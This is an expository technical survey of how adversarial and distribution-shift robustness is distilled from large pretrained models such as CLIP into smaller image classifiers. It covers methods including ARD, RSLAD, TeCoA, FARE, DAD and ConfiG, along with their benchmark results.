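# Distilling robustness from large pretrained and vision-language models into smaller ones

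## Background: distillation, two kinds of robustness, and robust CLIP teachers

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the method its usual form in 2015, and engineers have since used it to get accurate models onto phones, cameras and cheap servers. A foundation model, which is a large model pretrained on broad, often web-scale data and reused for many tasks, tends to keep working when images change in style or setting. With some further training, it can also resist images that an attacker has deliberately altered. A student that matches its teacher's accuracy on ordinary test images may still lack one or both of these kinds of robustness. Researchers have studied this mostly in image classifiers, especially CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that matches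 images with texts.

### The distillation loss

A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Ordinary training compares those probabilities with the correct label and nothing else. In distillation the student also has to match the teacher's full list of probabilities, its soft labels. Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, write the loss as

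L = (1 − α) · CE(S(x), y) + α · τ² · KL(S(x; τ), T(x; τ))

Here x is the image, y its label, S the student and T the teacher. CE, the cross-entropy, is the negative log of the probability that the student gives the correct class. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only when they agree. The temperature τ divides the logits before the softmax, so a higher value flattens the probabilities, and the weight α sets how much the teacher counts relative to the label. Dividing the logits also shrinks the gradients, and the factor τ² compensates for this.

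An example with three classes, cat, dog and truck, shows what the second term adds. For a picture of a cat, suppose the teacher's logits are 4, 2 and −1. At τ = 1 its probabilities are 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. At τ = 4 they are 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15, which makes the ranking of the two wrong answers much easier to learn from. A student with logits 3, 0 and 0 gives the cat a probability of 0.91, so its cross-entropy is only about 0.1 and training on the label alone would change it little. At τ = 4 the student's probabilities are 0.51, 0.24 and 0.24, and the KL term, multiplied by τ² = 16, is about 0.5. Nearly all of that term's gradient goes toward raising the score for dog and lowering the score for truck. The student thus learns that this cat looks more like a dog than a truck, which it couldn't learn from the label.

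### Two kinds of robustness and how researchers measure them

A distribution shift is a difference between training and test data that no attacker chose. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual test is to run the model on other pictures of the same classes. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs gathered by repeating the original procedure. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that an ordinary ImageNet classifier got wrong. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, fog or compression to the original test images at five strengths. The score is accuracy, except that papers using ImageNet-C often give an error rate relative to an older network, where lower is better. The test images are the same for every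 model.

An attacker, by contrast, makes an adversarial example for one particular model. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that raises the model's loss as far as possible while no pixel value moves by more than a budget ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 allows four steps up or down. According to Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, nobody can see a change of 2/255, while a user who pays close attention might notice one of 4/255. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

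δ ← Proj( δ + η · sign(∇ L(f(x + δ), y)) )

Each step moves every pixel value by η in the direction that increases the loss L of the model f, and Proj then brings the result back within the budget. PGD-10 uses ten such steps. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, and it means little unless the attack and ε are also reported.

AutoAttack, the stricter test, combines four attacks: two self-tuning versions of PGD with different losses, one that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, and the Square attack, which uses no gradients. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. The Square attack is included because some defences only spoil the gradient that PGD follows, which makes them look robust when they aren't.

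Measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack used. For TGA-ZSR, a defence for CLIP that uses text to steer the model's attention, *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang et al., 2026) reports an average accuracy across 14 datasets of 37.93% under PGD-10 but 0.07% under AutoAttack, both at ε = 1/255. The collapse may be due to how TGA-ZSR was trained rather than to the method itself. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) reports 28.89% under AutoAttack at the same budget after training it on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Results also vary widely between papers for undefended models. For the original CLIP on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2024) reports 42.18% under PGD-10 at 1/255, while *Finetune Like You Pretrain*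 reports 0.77% with the same size of CLIP and nominally the same attack. Robust accuracies can therefore be compared safely only within one paper, and each is an upper limit because a better attack can only lower it.

### Adversarial training, and why small networks gain less from it

Adversarial training is the most reliable known defence. It builds the attack into the training of the network f with weights θ:

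minimise over θ: E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of CE(f(x + δ), y) ]

For each batch of images, PGD first finds perturbations that fool the current network (the inner maximum), and training then adjusts the weights to classify the perturbed images correctly (the outer minimum). A popular variant, TRADES, trains on the clean image with its label and adds a KL term that pulls the prediction on the perturbed image x′ towards the prediction on the clean one. Both methods are slow because each PGD step needs its own pass through the network. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019), training a small network adversarially took 41 hours, while distilling it on clean images took about 5 hours with the same number of updates.

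Adversarial training also works less well for small networks. It requires the right answer everywhere in a small box around each training image, whereas ordinary training requires it only at the image itself. Where boxes of different classes lie close together, the boundary between the classes has to bend around all of them. A network with few parameters is less able to represent such a complicated boundary.

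The CIFAR-10 results from Goldblum and colleagues fit this account. After TRADES training, their WideResNet (46.2 million parameters) reached 84.92% accuracy on clean images and their MobileNetV2 (2.3 million) reached 83.59%, a gap of about one point. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, the usual budget for images this small, the WideResNet's accuracy was 56.61% and the MobileNetV2's was 44.79%, a gap of about twelve points.

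A larger network is not always more robust, though. With plain adversarial training instead of TRADES, the same WideResNet reached 45.75%, slightly below the MobileNetV2's 46.90%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, plain adversarial training gave the WideResNet 28.36% and the MobileNetV2 22.80%. A large network seems to be more robust than a small one only when the training method makes use of its extra capacity or the task is hard enough to need it. In those cases, distillation is the obvious way to try to transfer some of that robustness to the smaller network.

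### ARD and RSLAD: which images the teacher and the student receive

The simplest approach is ordinary distillation on clean images from a robust teacher, which Goldblum and colleagues found sometimes works. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 44.46% robust accuracy produced a MobileNetV2 student with 38.21%, while a non-robust teacher produced students with 0.0%. But a WideResNet trained the same way and just as robust as the ResNet-18 produced a student with only 5.46%, and on CIFAR-100 its student reached only 1.30%. Clean images alone don't show how the teacher responds to small perturbations of them, and whether the student responds the same way seems to depend partly on luck.

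Their remedy, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), changes what the student receives:

L = (1 − α) · CE(S(x; τ), y) + α · τ² · KL(S(x′; τ), T(x; τ))

The teacher gets the clean image x, and the student gets x′, which PGD has perturbed to raise the student's cross-entropy with the true label. The student therefore learns to match, on the perturbed image, the teacher's output on the clean one. Goldblum and colleagues also tried feeding x′ to the teacher, but both clean and robust accuracy fell. Keeping the teacher on clean images also means its outputs can be computed once and stored. In most of their experiments, they set α to 1, which removes the first term.

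With the TRADES WideResNet as teacher, the ARD student reached 50.42% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 46.90% for the best MobileNetV2 trained without a teacher. On CIFAR-100 it reached 27.64%, almost matching its teacher. ARD is itself a kind of adversarial training, and in a side experiment it produced students with 44.61% and 42.51% even from ordinary, non-robust teachers. Most of the student's robustness therefore comes from training on perturbed images, whichever teacher supplies the target. The robust teacher adds six to eight points over a non-robust one and three and a half over having no teacher, so the fair baseline for a robust student is the same network after adversarial training without a teacher, rather than after ordinary training.

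ARD still uses the true label to build the attack. Zi and colleagues removed it altogether. In their method, robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD), the loss is

L = (1 − α) · KL(S(x), T(x)) + α · KL(S(x′), T(x))

and x′ is the image within the budget that makes KL(S(x′), T(x)) largest. The student receives the clean and the perturbed image, the teacher again only the clean one, and the temperature stays at 1. The methods differ as follows.

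| Method | Teacher receives | Student receives | The attack increases | Use of the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | clean image | clean image | (no attack) | optional, in the loss |
| TRADES | clean image (the network is its own teacher) | clean and perturbed | distance from its own clean prediction | in the loss |
| ARD | clean image | perturbed, and clean if α is below 1 | cross-entropy with the true label | in the attack, and in the loss if α is below 1 |
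| RSLAD | clean image | clean and perturbed | distance from the teacher's clean prediction | none |

Under AutoAttack at 8/255, Zi and colleagues' WideResNet teacher had 53.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 student reached 51.49% with RSLAD, 49.19% with ARD and 49.23% with TRADES, which uses no separate teacher, so ARD had no advantage over TRADES for this student under the stricter attack. The ranking was clearer for the smaller MobileNetV2, which reached 50.17% with RSLAD, 48.34% with ARD and 47.17% with TRADES. For ResNet-18, they also tested using the teacher's soft labels separately in the attack and in the training loss. Using them only in the attack raised ARD from 49.70% (with longer training) to 50.35%, using them only in the training loss gave 49.94%, and using them in both gave RSLAD's 51.49%. These gains are one to three points on a small benchmark, but they bring the students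 within two or three points of a teacher many times their size.

### How CLIP classifies, and where it fails

CLIP consists of an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, which turn images and texts into vectors in a common space. OpenAI trained the two on 400 million image–text pairs from the web with a contrastive loss. In each batch, an image's vector must lie closer to the vector of its own caption than to those of the other captions, and the same holds in the other direction. To classify an image, one writes a short text for every class, such as "a photo of a dog", and takes the class whose text vector points most nearly in the same direction as the image vector:

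predicted class = arg max over k of cos(φ(x), ψ(t_k))

Here t_k is the text for class k. This is zero-shot classification, because CLIP needs no training on the task. A softmax over the cosines gives soft labels for any list of classes, so CLIP can act as a distillation teacher on tasks it was not trained on.

Used this way, CLIP handles distribution shifts well, most likely because its pretraining data is so broad. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that CLIP ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer, scores 75.5% on ImageNet, 69.8% on ImageNet-V2, 70.8% on ImageNet-A, 87.8% on ImageNet-R and 59.6% on ImageNet-Sketch. Under adversarial attack with a budget of 4/255, a sister model that takes slightly larger images scored zero on all five.

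The two results do not contradict each other. The contrastive loss trained CLIP to match unmodified web pictures with their text, but did not constrain how the encoder responds to small changes in pixel values. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has about 150,000 values. An attacker who follows the gradient can change each one slightly in the direction that turns the image vector away from the correct text, and these small changes add up. More varied training pictures help little, because patterns tuned to one encoder's weaknesses practically never occur in natural pictures. An ordinary CLIP is thus a candidate for teaching robustness to shifts, but it has no adversarial robustness to pass on, so researchers have had to train it further.

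### Making CLIP robust: TeCoA and FARE

Adversarial training from scratch on hundreds of millions of images is expensive, so the first robust versions of CLIP came from fine-tuning, that is, from a short extra round of training. Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). It leaves the text encoder alone and trains the image encoder on perturbed ImageNet pictures z, with the cosines to the class texts as logits:

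L = −log [ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y))) / Σ_k exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_k))) ]

PGD chooses z within ε of the original picture to maximize this loss. TeCoA is thus standard adversarial training with the class texts in place of a final layer. Mao and colleagues reported an average robustness gain of more than 31 points over the original CLIP on ImageNet and 15 datasets not used in fine-tuning.

Schlarmann and colleagues saw two faults in this. The loss only involves the texts for ImageNet's own classes, so nothing protects the encoder's behaviour towards other texts, and accuracy on other tasks drops. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of a vector, so training may change the lengths arbitrarily, which harms any system that uses the raw vectors. Their alternative, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), needs neither labels nor texts:

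L = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖²

The new encoder φ is trained to map a perturbed image z to the vector that the frozen original encoder φ_orig produces for the clean image x. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if the two vectors are close, their cosine similarities to any text embedding are also close. As in ARD, the teacher receives the clean image and the student the perturbed one, but here the student is the same size as the teacher and starts as a copy of it. Training took two passes over ImageNet, about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP.

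They compared both methods on ViT-L/14, using the first two attacks of AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The budget in the first column is the fine-tuning budget, and "others" is the average over 13 datasets other than ImageNet.

| Image encoder | Clean, ImageNet | Clean, others | At 2/255, ImageNet | At 2/255, others | At 4/255, ImageNet | At 4/255, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
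| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 60.0 | 62.3 | 43.6 | 37.3 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 43.1 | 16.6 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 54.2 | 60.6 | 42.3 | 44.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 61.1 | 52.4 | 45.9 | 33.3 | 32.4 |

TeCoA does better on ImageNet, whose labels it used, while FARE keeps about seven points more clean accuracy on the other 13 datasets. FARE's narrow lead on those datasets at 4/255 is somewhat doubtful because it depends on PCAM, a medical task with two classes. The FARE encoder scores 50.0% on PCAM's clean images and 50.2% under attack, which is chance level, and an attack can't lower the accuracy of a model that always gives the same answer. Without PCAM, the two methods tie at about 31%.

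FARE is less robust than TeCoA in some settings. Xing and colleagues retrained both methods at 1/255 on ViT-B/32, a smaller CLIP, and measured accuracies under AutoAttack of 20.97% for FARE and 32.17% for TeCoA. Their clean accuracies were 59.45% and 51.35%, respectively. Choosing between them as teachers involves a trade-off, because TeCoA is more robust, especially on the classes it trained on, while FARE stays closer to the original CLIP.

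Work on small CLIP models mostly uses a perturbation budget of 1/255, and work on large ones mostly uses 2/255 or 4/255. Robustness at one budget carries over poorly to a much larger one. In tests by Xing and colleagues, no encoder trained at 1/255 kept more than 4.15% average accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

### Later variants, and what they cost in robustness to shifts

PMG-AFT, the method of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, keeps the TeCoA loss and adds two KL terms. The first pulls the fine-tuned model's prediction on a perturbed image towards the original CLIP's prediction on the same perturbed image, and the second pulls it towards the fine-tuned model's prediction on the clean image. Unlike in ARD, the guiding model receives the perturbed input, even though it is easy to fool. Adding the first term mainly helped clean accuracy, raising the average over 16 datasets from 46.99% to 58.28%.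 Adding the second lowered clean accuracy somewhat but improved robustness. After fine-tuning on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255, the full method had 55.71% clean accuracy and 17.91% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.99% and 10.33% for TeCoA.

PMG-AFT's advantage over TeCoA shrinks when the fine-tuning uses ImageNet. Xing and colleagues found it ahead by about three points on clean images and two under AutoAttack. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) found no gain on clean images (43.1% against 43.3%) and a gain of about two points under AutoAttack at 4/255. Help from the original model seems to matter most when the fine-tuning dataset is small and narrow.

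Much of the newest work changes the text side. Waseda and colleagues replace class names with detailed captions when they build the attack, so that the perturbation targets everything in the picture, not only the labelled object. Zhang and colleagues found that perturbations aimed at the phrase "a photo of a …" often fail against richer descriptions of the same class. In their test, every perturbed picture matched the stock phrase less well than before, but only 64.8% matched a set of written descriptions less well. They therefore attack several descriptions at once, which gained 3.85 points over the best earlier method under 100-step PGD and 1.17 under AutoAttack.

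Xing and colleagues instead replaced the labelled dataset with a million image–text pairs from the web. Their method, AdvFLYP, fine-tunes CLIP on perturbed versions of these images with CLIP's own contrastive loss. Its full version reached 55.84% clean accuracy and 37.74% under AutoAttack at 1/255, compared with 54.25% and 33.89% for PMG-AFT. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports a mean gain of 6.4% in robustness over FARE at 1/255, but under 20-step PGD, which is an easier test than AutoAttack. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares eight methods after fine-tuning on captioned web images. TeCoA had the lowest clean accuracy in almost every case, so changing the training data alone does not fix its loss of clean accuracy.

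All these methods start from a CLIP model that handles distribution shifts well, and fine-tuning damages that ability unevenly. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the ViT-L/14 models and their own model, ΔCLIP, on the ImageNet distribution-shift datasets, both on clean images and under adversarial attack at 4/255. The figures are again percentage accuracies.

| Model and test | ImageNet | V2 | A | R | Sketch |
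|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, clean | 75.5 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 87.8 | 59.6 |
| TeCoA (4/255), clean | 74.9 | 64.1 | 19.8 | 74.4 | 54.2 |
| FARE (4/255), clean | 70.8 | 62.2 | 23.7 | 80.2 | 56.7 |
| ΔCLIP, clean | 74.8 | 66.7 | 46.1 | 91.3 | 68.3 |
| TeCoA (4/255), attacked | 42.5 | 30.6 | 3.0 | 41.9 | 34.3 |
| FARE (4/255), attacked | 35.4 | 23.3 | 2.6 | 40.7 | 30.9 |
| ΔCLIP, attacked | 60.0 | 49.4 | 21.6 | 81.5 | 57.4 |

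The TeCoA encoder loses less than a point of clean accuracy on ImageNet, but it loses 51 points on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A, where the FARE encoder loses 47. Accuracy falls far less on sketches and new photographs. A student distilled from either encoder therefore learns from a teacher that has gained adversarial robustness but lost some robustness to natural distribution shifts. The FARE version trained against weaker attacks, at 2/255, keeps 40.6% accuracy on ImageNet-A, but its ImageNet accuracy falls to 17.4% under attack at 4/255.

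ΔCLIP avoids much of this loss by using adversarial training during pretraining. It trains on CLIP's contrastive task with web-scale data, using images perturbed to match the wrong captions, while its text encoder, pretrained on clean data, stays frozen. To limit computation, Wang, Xie and colleagues started with 112 by 112 pixel images and two PGD steps, then increased these to 336 by 336 pixels and four steps. ΔCLIP is the strongest of these models under attack on all five test sets, but part of its lead over the fine-tuned models may come from its bigger network (ViT-H/14), larger input images or different training data (DataComp-1B, with machine-written captions mixed in). Its image encoder has roughly 630 million parameters, compared with 2.3 million for the MobileNetV2 that Goldblum and colleagues used as a student.

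## Ordinary CLIP distilled on ImageNet: discrete adversarial distillation

In *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic attempt to transfer CLIP's robustness to distribution shifts to small image classifiers. They used CLIP ViT-L/14, without adversarial fine-tuning, as the teacher and trained the students on ImageNet. They also wanted to test a conjecture that larger models do not make better teachers, because a small network may be unable to match the outputs of a much larger one. If so, a foundation model would be a poor teacher.

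### Plain distillation on photographs

The simplest test is ordinary distillation on clean ImageNet photographs. With CLIP as the teacher, this raised the ImageNet-R accuracy of a ResNet-34, a convolutional network with about 22 million parameters, from 32.4% to 41.2%. ImageNet-R consists of renditions such as paintings, cartoons and toys, which the student had hardly seen in training. CLIP's soft labels for photographs must therefore contain information that also helps with renditions, probably because they reflect which classes have similar shapes and parts.

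Even after a gain of nearly nine points, the student remains far below its teacher. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) removed the obvious explanation for such a gap, the student's smaller size, by giving a student the same architecture as its teacher, a pretrained CLIP encoder. They started the student from random weights and trained it to minimise the Euclidean distance between its output vectors and the teacher's. They then trained a linear classifier on top of each encoder and tested both on eight datasets with distribution shifts, repeating the procedure for six pretrained models.

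They measured effective robustness, which corrects for the fact that models with higher ordinary accuracy usually do better on shifted images too. If standard models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet typically score 40% on the shifted sets, a model that scores 75% and 60% has an effective robustness of 20 points. The distilled students were as large as their teachers and roughly matched them on test images from the training distribution. But on the ImageNet shifts they closed only about half of the gap between standard models and the teachers, and they did worse on DomainNet (which mixes photographs, paintings and sketches) and iWildCam (wildlife pictures from camera traps).

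Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of robustness to the way neural networks learn. In their mathematical model, an image contains core features, which determine its class, and background features, which are independent of the class. A network could classify the images just as well without using the background. But a neuron in a two-layer ReLU network tends to activate more for one class than for the other, and each update moves its weights towards everything in the images that activated it, including the background. When the background changes at test time, the neuron's response changes too. A linear network does not have this problem, because the background parts of the updates from the two classes cancel out. Experiments they report on deep networks point to the same mechanism, but it is harder to establish whether it causes most of the loss of robustness in a deep network distilled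 from CLIP.

A simpler possible explanation is that CLIP has seen the test styles and the student hasn't. Zhang and colleagues reject it because an earlier study removed images resembling the test sets from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP remained robust. That argument looks weaker now. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell natural images from renditions and ran it on the earlier study's pruned dataset. About 12% of the images were still renditions, or 6% if they counted only the most certain cases. The pruning had removed near-copies of test images but left roughly 12 to 22 million other renditions.

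They then built a training set of 57 million natural images from LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. A CLIP trained on this set did noticeably worse on renditions than one trained on the full mixture. By their strictest count, at least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION data, some 16 million pictures, are renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet. A sketch of a dog is therefore fairly familiar to CLIP. A student trained on ImageNet has to infer how its teacher would treat the sketch from how the teacher treats photographs of dogs, and many functions that agree on the photographs can differ on the sketch. Both accounts suggest showing the student other images as well and letting the teacher label them.

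### Making harder training images

For those other images, Zhou and colleagues adapted discrete adversarial training (DAT), which Mao, Chen and colleagues had developed for training without a teacher in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (2022). DAT was designed to address two problems with ordinary adversarial images. Their faint pixel noise hardly ever occurs in real pictures, and training on them usually lowers accuracy on clean images. In language, by contrast, an adversarial change might be a typo, which a model will encounter in practice.

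To make images more like text, DAT uses a VQGAN, a network that compresses an image into entries from a fixed list and rebuilds it. The encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors. A quantiser replaces each vector with the nearest one in a learned codebook, and the decoder draws an image from the result. In the version that worked best, the codebook had 16,384 entries and the grid was eight times coarser than the image in each direction, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 28 by 28, or 784, codebook entries. If Q stands for this whole process and f for the classifier in training, DAT computes

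x̂ = Q(x)

δ = α · ∇ L(f(x̂), y), with the gradient taken at x̂

x′ = Q(x + δ)

and trains the classifier on x′ with the true label y. The first line rebuilds the image. The second finds the direction in pixel space that raises the classifier's loss, with α = 0.1 as the default step size, and the third adds this perturbation to the original image and passes the sum through the VQGAN again. Choosing the nearest codebook entry has no useful derivative, so DAT simply treats the gradient at the rebuilt image as if it were the gradient at the original. This also avoids running gradients back through the VQGAN, which would more than triple the memory and computation of ordinary adversarial training.

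There is no limit ε on how much a pixel's value may change. The second pass through the VQGAN restricts the changes instead, because the decoder can only produce what the codebook can express, which removes most fine noise. In the resulting image, some patches have been replaced by other plausible patches. Mao and colleagues compared adversarial images with real ones using the FID score, where lower means closer to real images. Their images scored 14.65, and ordinary adversarial examples scored 65.18.

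Discrete adversarial distillation (DAD), the method of Zhou and colleagues, aims the perturbation at the teacher instead of the student. It takes one gradient step that raises CLIP's loss on an image and passes the perturbed image through a VQGAN. If CLIP still gives the right class for the result, DAD stores it, and otherwise throws it away. The student then trains on the clean image x and the stored image x′ together. Leaving out the weights, its loss is

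L = CE(S(x), y) + KL(S(x), T(x)) + KL(S(x′), T(x′))

The first term trains the student to predict the photographs' correct labels, and the second is plain distillation from CLIP. The third trains the student to match CLIP on the altered image, where CLIP is usually less certain. Zhou and colleagues set the distillation temperature to 4 and the weight to 0.5.

The third term differs from ARD and RSLAD, which can use the teacher's prediction on the clean image as the target because their perturbations are too small to change what the image shows. A VQGAN image can differ visibly from the original, so the target has to be the teacher's prediction on the new image. The filter matters because a teacher that misclassifies x′ would pass its mistake on to the student. When the teacher still gets the class right but with less confidence, its prediction shows the student which other classes the image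 has moved towards.

Attacking the teacher also saves computation. CLIP stays fixed, so DAD can make its adversarial images once and reuse them, whereas DAT has to make new ones throughout training because its classifier changes with every update. Zhou and colleagues put DAD's total computation at about twice that of standard training.

Both methods use a gradient step as well as passing images through a VQGAN, and the DAT experiments tested whether the VQGAN alone would be enough. Setting the step size α to zero gave high clean accuracy but the lowest robustness of all settings, so most of the benefit came from the perturbation. With a larger step (α = 0.4), a ResNet-50 reached its best adversarial robustness but did worse on shifted images, while a ViT lost little.

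The best VQGAN was pretrained on OpenImages, a different and larger photo collection than ImageNet, but this seems to have given DAT a negligible advantage over methods restricted to ImageNet. Using VQGANs with a sixteen-fold coarser grid, DAT scored 40.64% on ImageNet-R when the VQGAN was trained on OpenImages and 40.66% when it was trained on ImageNet. The finer grid made more difference, raising the score to 41.90%.

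### Results on renditions and sketches

The main student was a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer of about 86 million parameters. The table compares it with the same architecture trained in other ways. AugReg is a strong recipe of standard augmentations, and Pyramid AT is a form of adversarial training for transformers that perturbs images at several scales at once. The first three rows come from Mao and colleagues, and all figures are accuracies in percent.

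| Training of ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| AugReg | 39.46 | 29.16 |
| AugReg with Pyramid AT | 47.30 | 36.87 |
| AugReg with DAT | 47.34 | 34.77 |
| DAD, with CLIP as teacher | 65.1 | 46.1 |

DAD beats DAT by 17.8 points on renditions and 11.3 on sketches. The introduction to Zhou and colleagues' paper swaps these two gains, but its results tables have the correct numbers. Pyramid AT did better than DAT on sketches, and DAD beats it by about nine points.

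These margins are very large for this kind of benchmark, but DAT and Pyramid AT train on ImageNet alone, whereas DAD also learns from CLIP, which was trained on a great many drawings from the web. That probably explains why the gains are so large on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch in particular. Comparing the student with its teacher is more informative. Wang, Xie and colleagues measured 87.8% on ImageNet-R and 59.6% on ImageNet-Sketch for CLIP ViT-L/14. The DAD student closes a little over half of the gap between the AugReg model and CLIP on both sets. Zhang and colleagues found a similar fraction when students simply imitated CLIP's vectors, though they used a different measure and students as large as their teachers.

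For ResNet-50, the choice of baseline matters even more. DAT alone brings this network to 41.90% on ImageNet-R and 27.27% on ImageNet-Sketch. Mao and colleagues also trained it with DeepAugment and AugMix, two augmentation methods that distort and blend the training images. This combination reached 46.77% and 32.62% without adversarial images, and 47.88% and 34.98% with DAT added. Zhou and colleagues left the combination out of their comparison, so a margin over plain DAT overstates what a CLIP teacher adds to the best available training of a ResNet-50, by about six points on ImageNet-R and nearly eight on ImageNet-Sketch.

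A comparison with other distillation methods is fairer, since each can use the same teacher. Zhou and colleagues compared DAD with ordinary distillation, ARD, RSLAD and DIST, and found that DAD did best overall on shifted images. DIST was designed for teachers much stronger than their students. It requires only that the student's predictions correlate with the teacher's, which is easier than matching every probability. ARD and RSLAD train on small pixel perturbations, and there is little reason to expect those to help with paintings. The teacher alone still contributes a good deal, since ResNet-34 gained almost nine points on ImageNet-R from distillation on unaltered images.

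### What the theory proves

Zhou and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, in four lemmas, for generating the images with a robust teacher. It stops short of what they need. The final lemma bounds how far apart the results of two sources of augmented images can be. Loosely, if R_A and R_B are the errors that go with sources A and B, it has the form

|R_A − R_B| ≤ C

for some quantity C that depends on the sources. This statement stays the same when A and B change places. If C is five points, a student trained on the teacher's images could be five points better than one trained on other images, or five points worse. A small C shows that the choice hardly matters, and a large one shows nothing at all. The claim that a robust teacher makes better images thus rests on the experiments.

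A result with a direction in it came later, from Popp, Laube and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation*. They start from the gap between a student's average loss on test images and on training images, Ω = R_test − R_train, and ask what happens to it when a share α of the training data is replaced by generated images with loss R_gen. The new gap is

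Ω_aug = R_test − [(1 − α) · R_train + α · R_gen] = Ω − α · (R_gen − R_train)

so it shrinks when the student finds the generated images harder than the original ones, provided α is small enough not to overshoot. Their proposition gives conditions under which this must happen. The generated images have to be clearly harder for the student than for the teacher, the original images about equally hard for both, and the teacher close to the true class probabilities on all of them. An image that merely confuses everyone does not qualify.

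The proposition is a useful guide to which images to generate, but it also proves less than it might seem to, because it keeps the student fixed. Suppose the student's loss is 0.1 on the training images, 1.1 on the test images and 2.1 on the generated ones. The gap Ω is then 1.0. If half of the training data is now generated, the average training loss becomes 1.1 and the gap vanishes, but the test loss is unchanged. The training loss has only become a better estimate of the test loss. It is plausible that further training on the mixture then lowers the test loss, and Popp and colleagues support this with experiments.

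DAD's images are not obviously the right ones by this criterion. DAD looks for images that are hard for the teacher and keeps those the teacher still gets right, but it doesn't check whether they are even harder for the student. Many of them may be, since the student is the weaker model.

### Generating images where the student and the teacher disagree

The method that Popp and colleagues built on this idea, ConfiG, searches directly for such images. It uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text and can also edit existing ones, and adjusts the edit to minimise

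S(x′)_y² + (1 − T(x′)_y)²

where the subscript y marks the probability given to the target class. The first term pushes the student's confidence in that class down, and the second pushes the teacher's confidence up. A separate student, trained only on the real images, serves for the search, so the edits expose whatever shortcuts it has learned.

The experiments use small training sets that deliberately leave out some kinds of images. In CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell women from men, but the training images show only young blond women and old men who are not blond. In SpuCo Birds, the training images show waterbirds over water and landbirds over land, and the test set adds the reverse combinations. BAR shows six sports, with different locations in the training and test images. The teacher was a CLIP ViT-L/14, and the student was a ViT-T, a very small transformer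 already pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. Diff-Mix, the strongest earlier method, edits images to look more like another class without using the teacher or student. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over six training runs for the students, and "worst" refers to the group with the lowest accuracy.

| Model or training images | CelebA-HQ, all | CelebA-HQ, worst | SpuCo Birds, all | SpuCo Birds, worst | BAR |
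|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP teacher | 99.03 | 91.89 | 96.90 | 93.80 | 95.72 |
| Student, real images only | 93.98 | 53.44 | 56.53 | 12.97 | 37.69 |
| Student, Diff-Mix | 97.36 | 70.63 | 69.49 | 32.13 | 59.28 |
| Student, ConfiG | 97.76 | 88.15 | 73.38 | 39.50 | 58.66 |

The second row shows how badly plain distillation can fail when some groups are missing from the training images. The teacher identifies at least 93.80% of the birds in every group, but its student identifies only 12.97% in the worst group, far below chance for two classes, because it has learned to classify the background. Nearly all of the test images on which student and teacher disagreed, 96% on CelebA-HQ and 94% on SpuCo Birds, came from groups missing in training. Average accuracy can hide this failure completely, as the 93.98% on CelebA-HQ does.

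ConfiG almost closes the gap on portraits but leaves the bird student more than 50 points behind its teacher on the worst group. Methods that need less compute also help. On BAR, distillation on real images alone reached 61.65% with AutoAugment (a standard set of augmentations) and stronger cropping and flips, above the 58.66% that ConfiG reached with simple crops. Adding ConfiG to the stronger augmentations gave 69.78%, so the two approaches are complementary.

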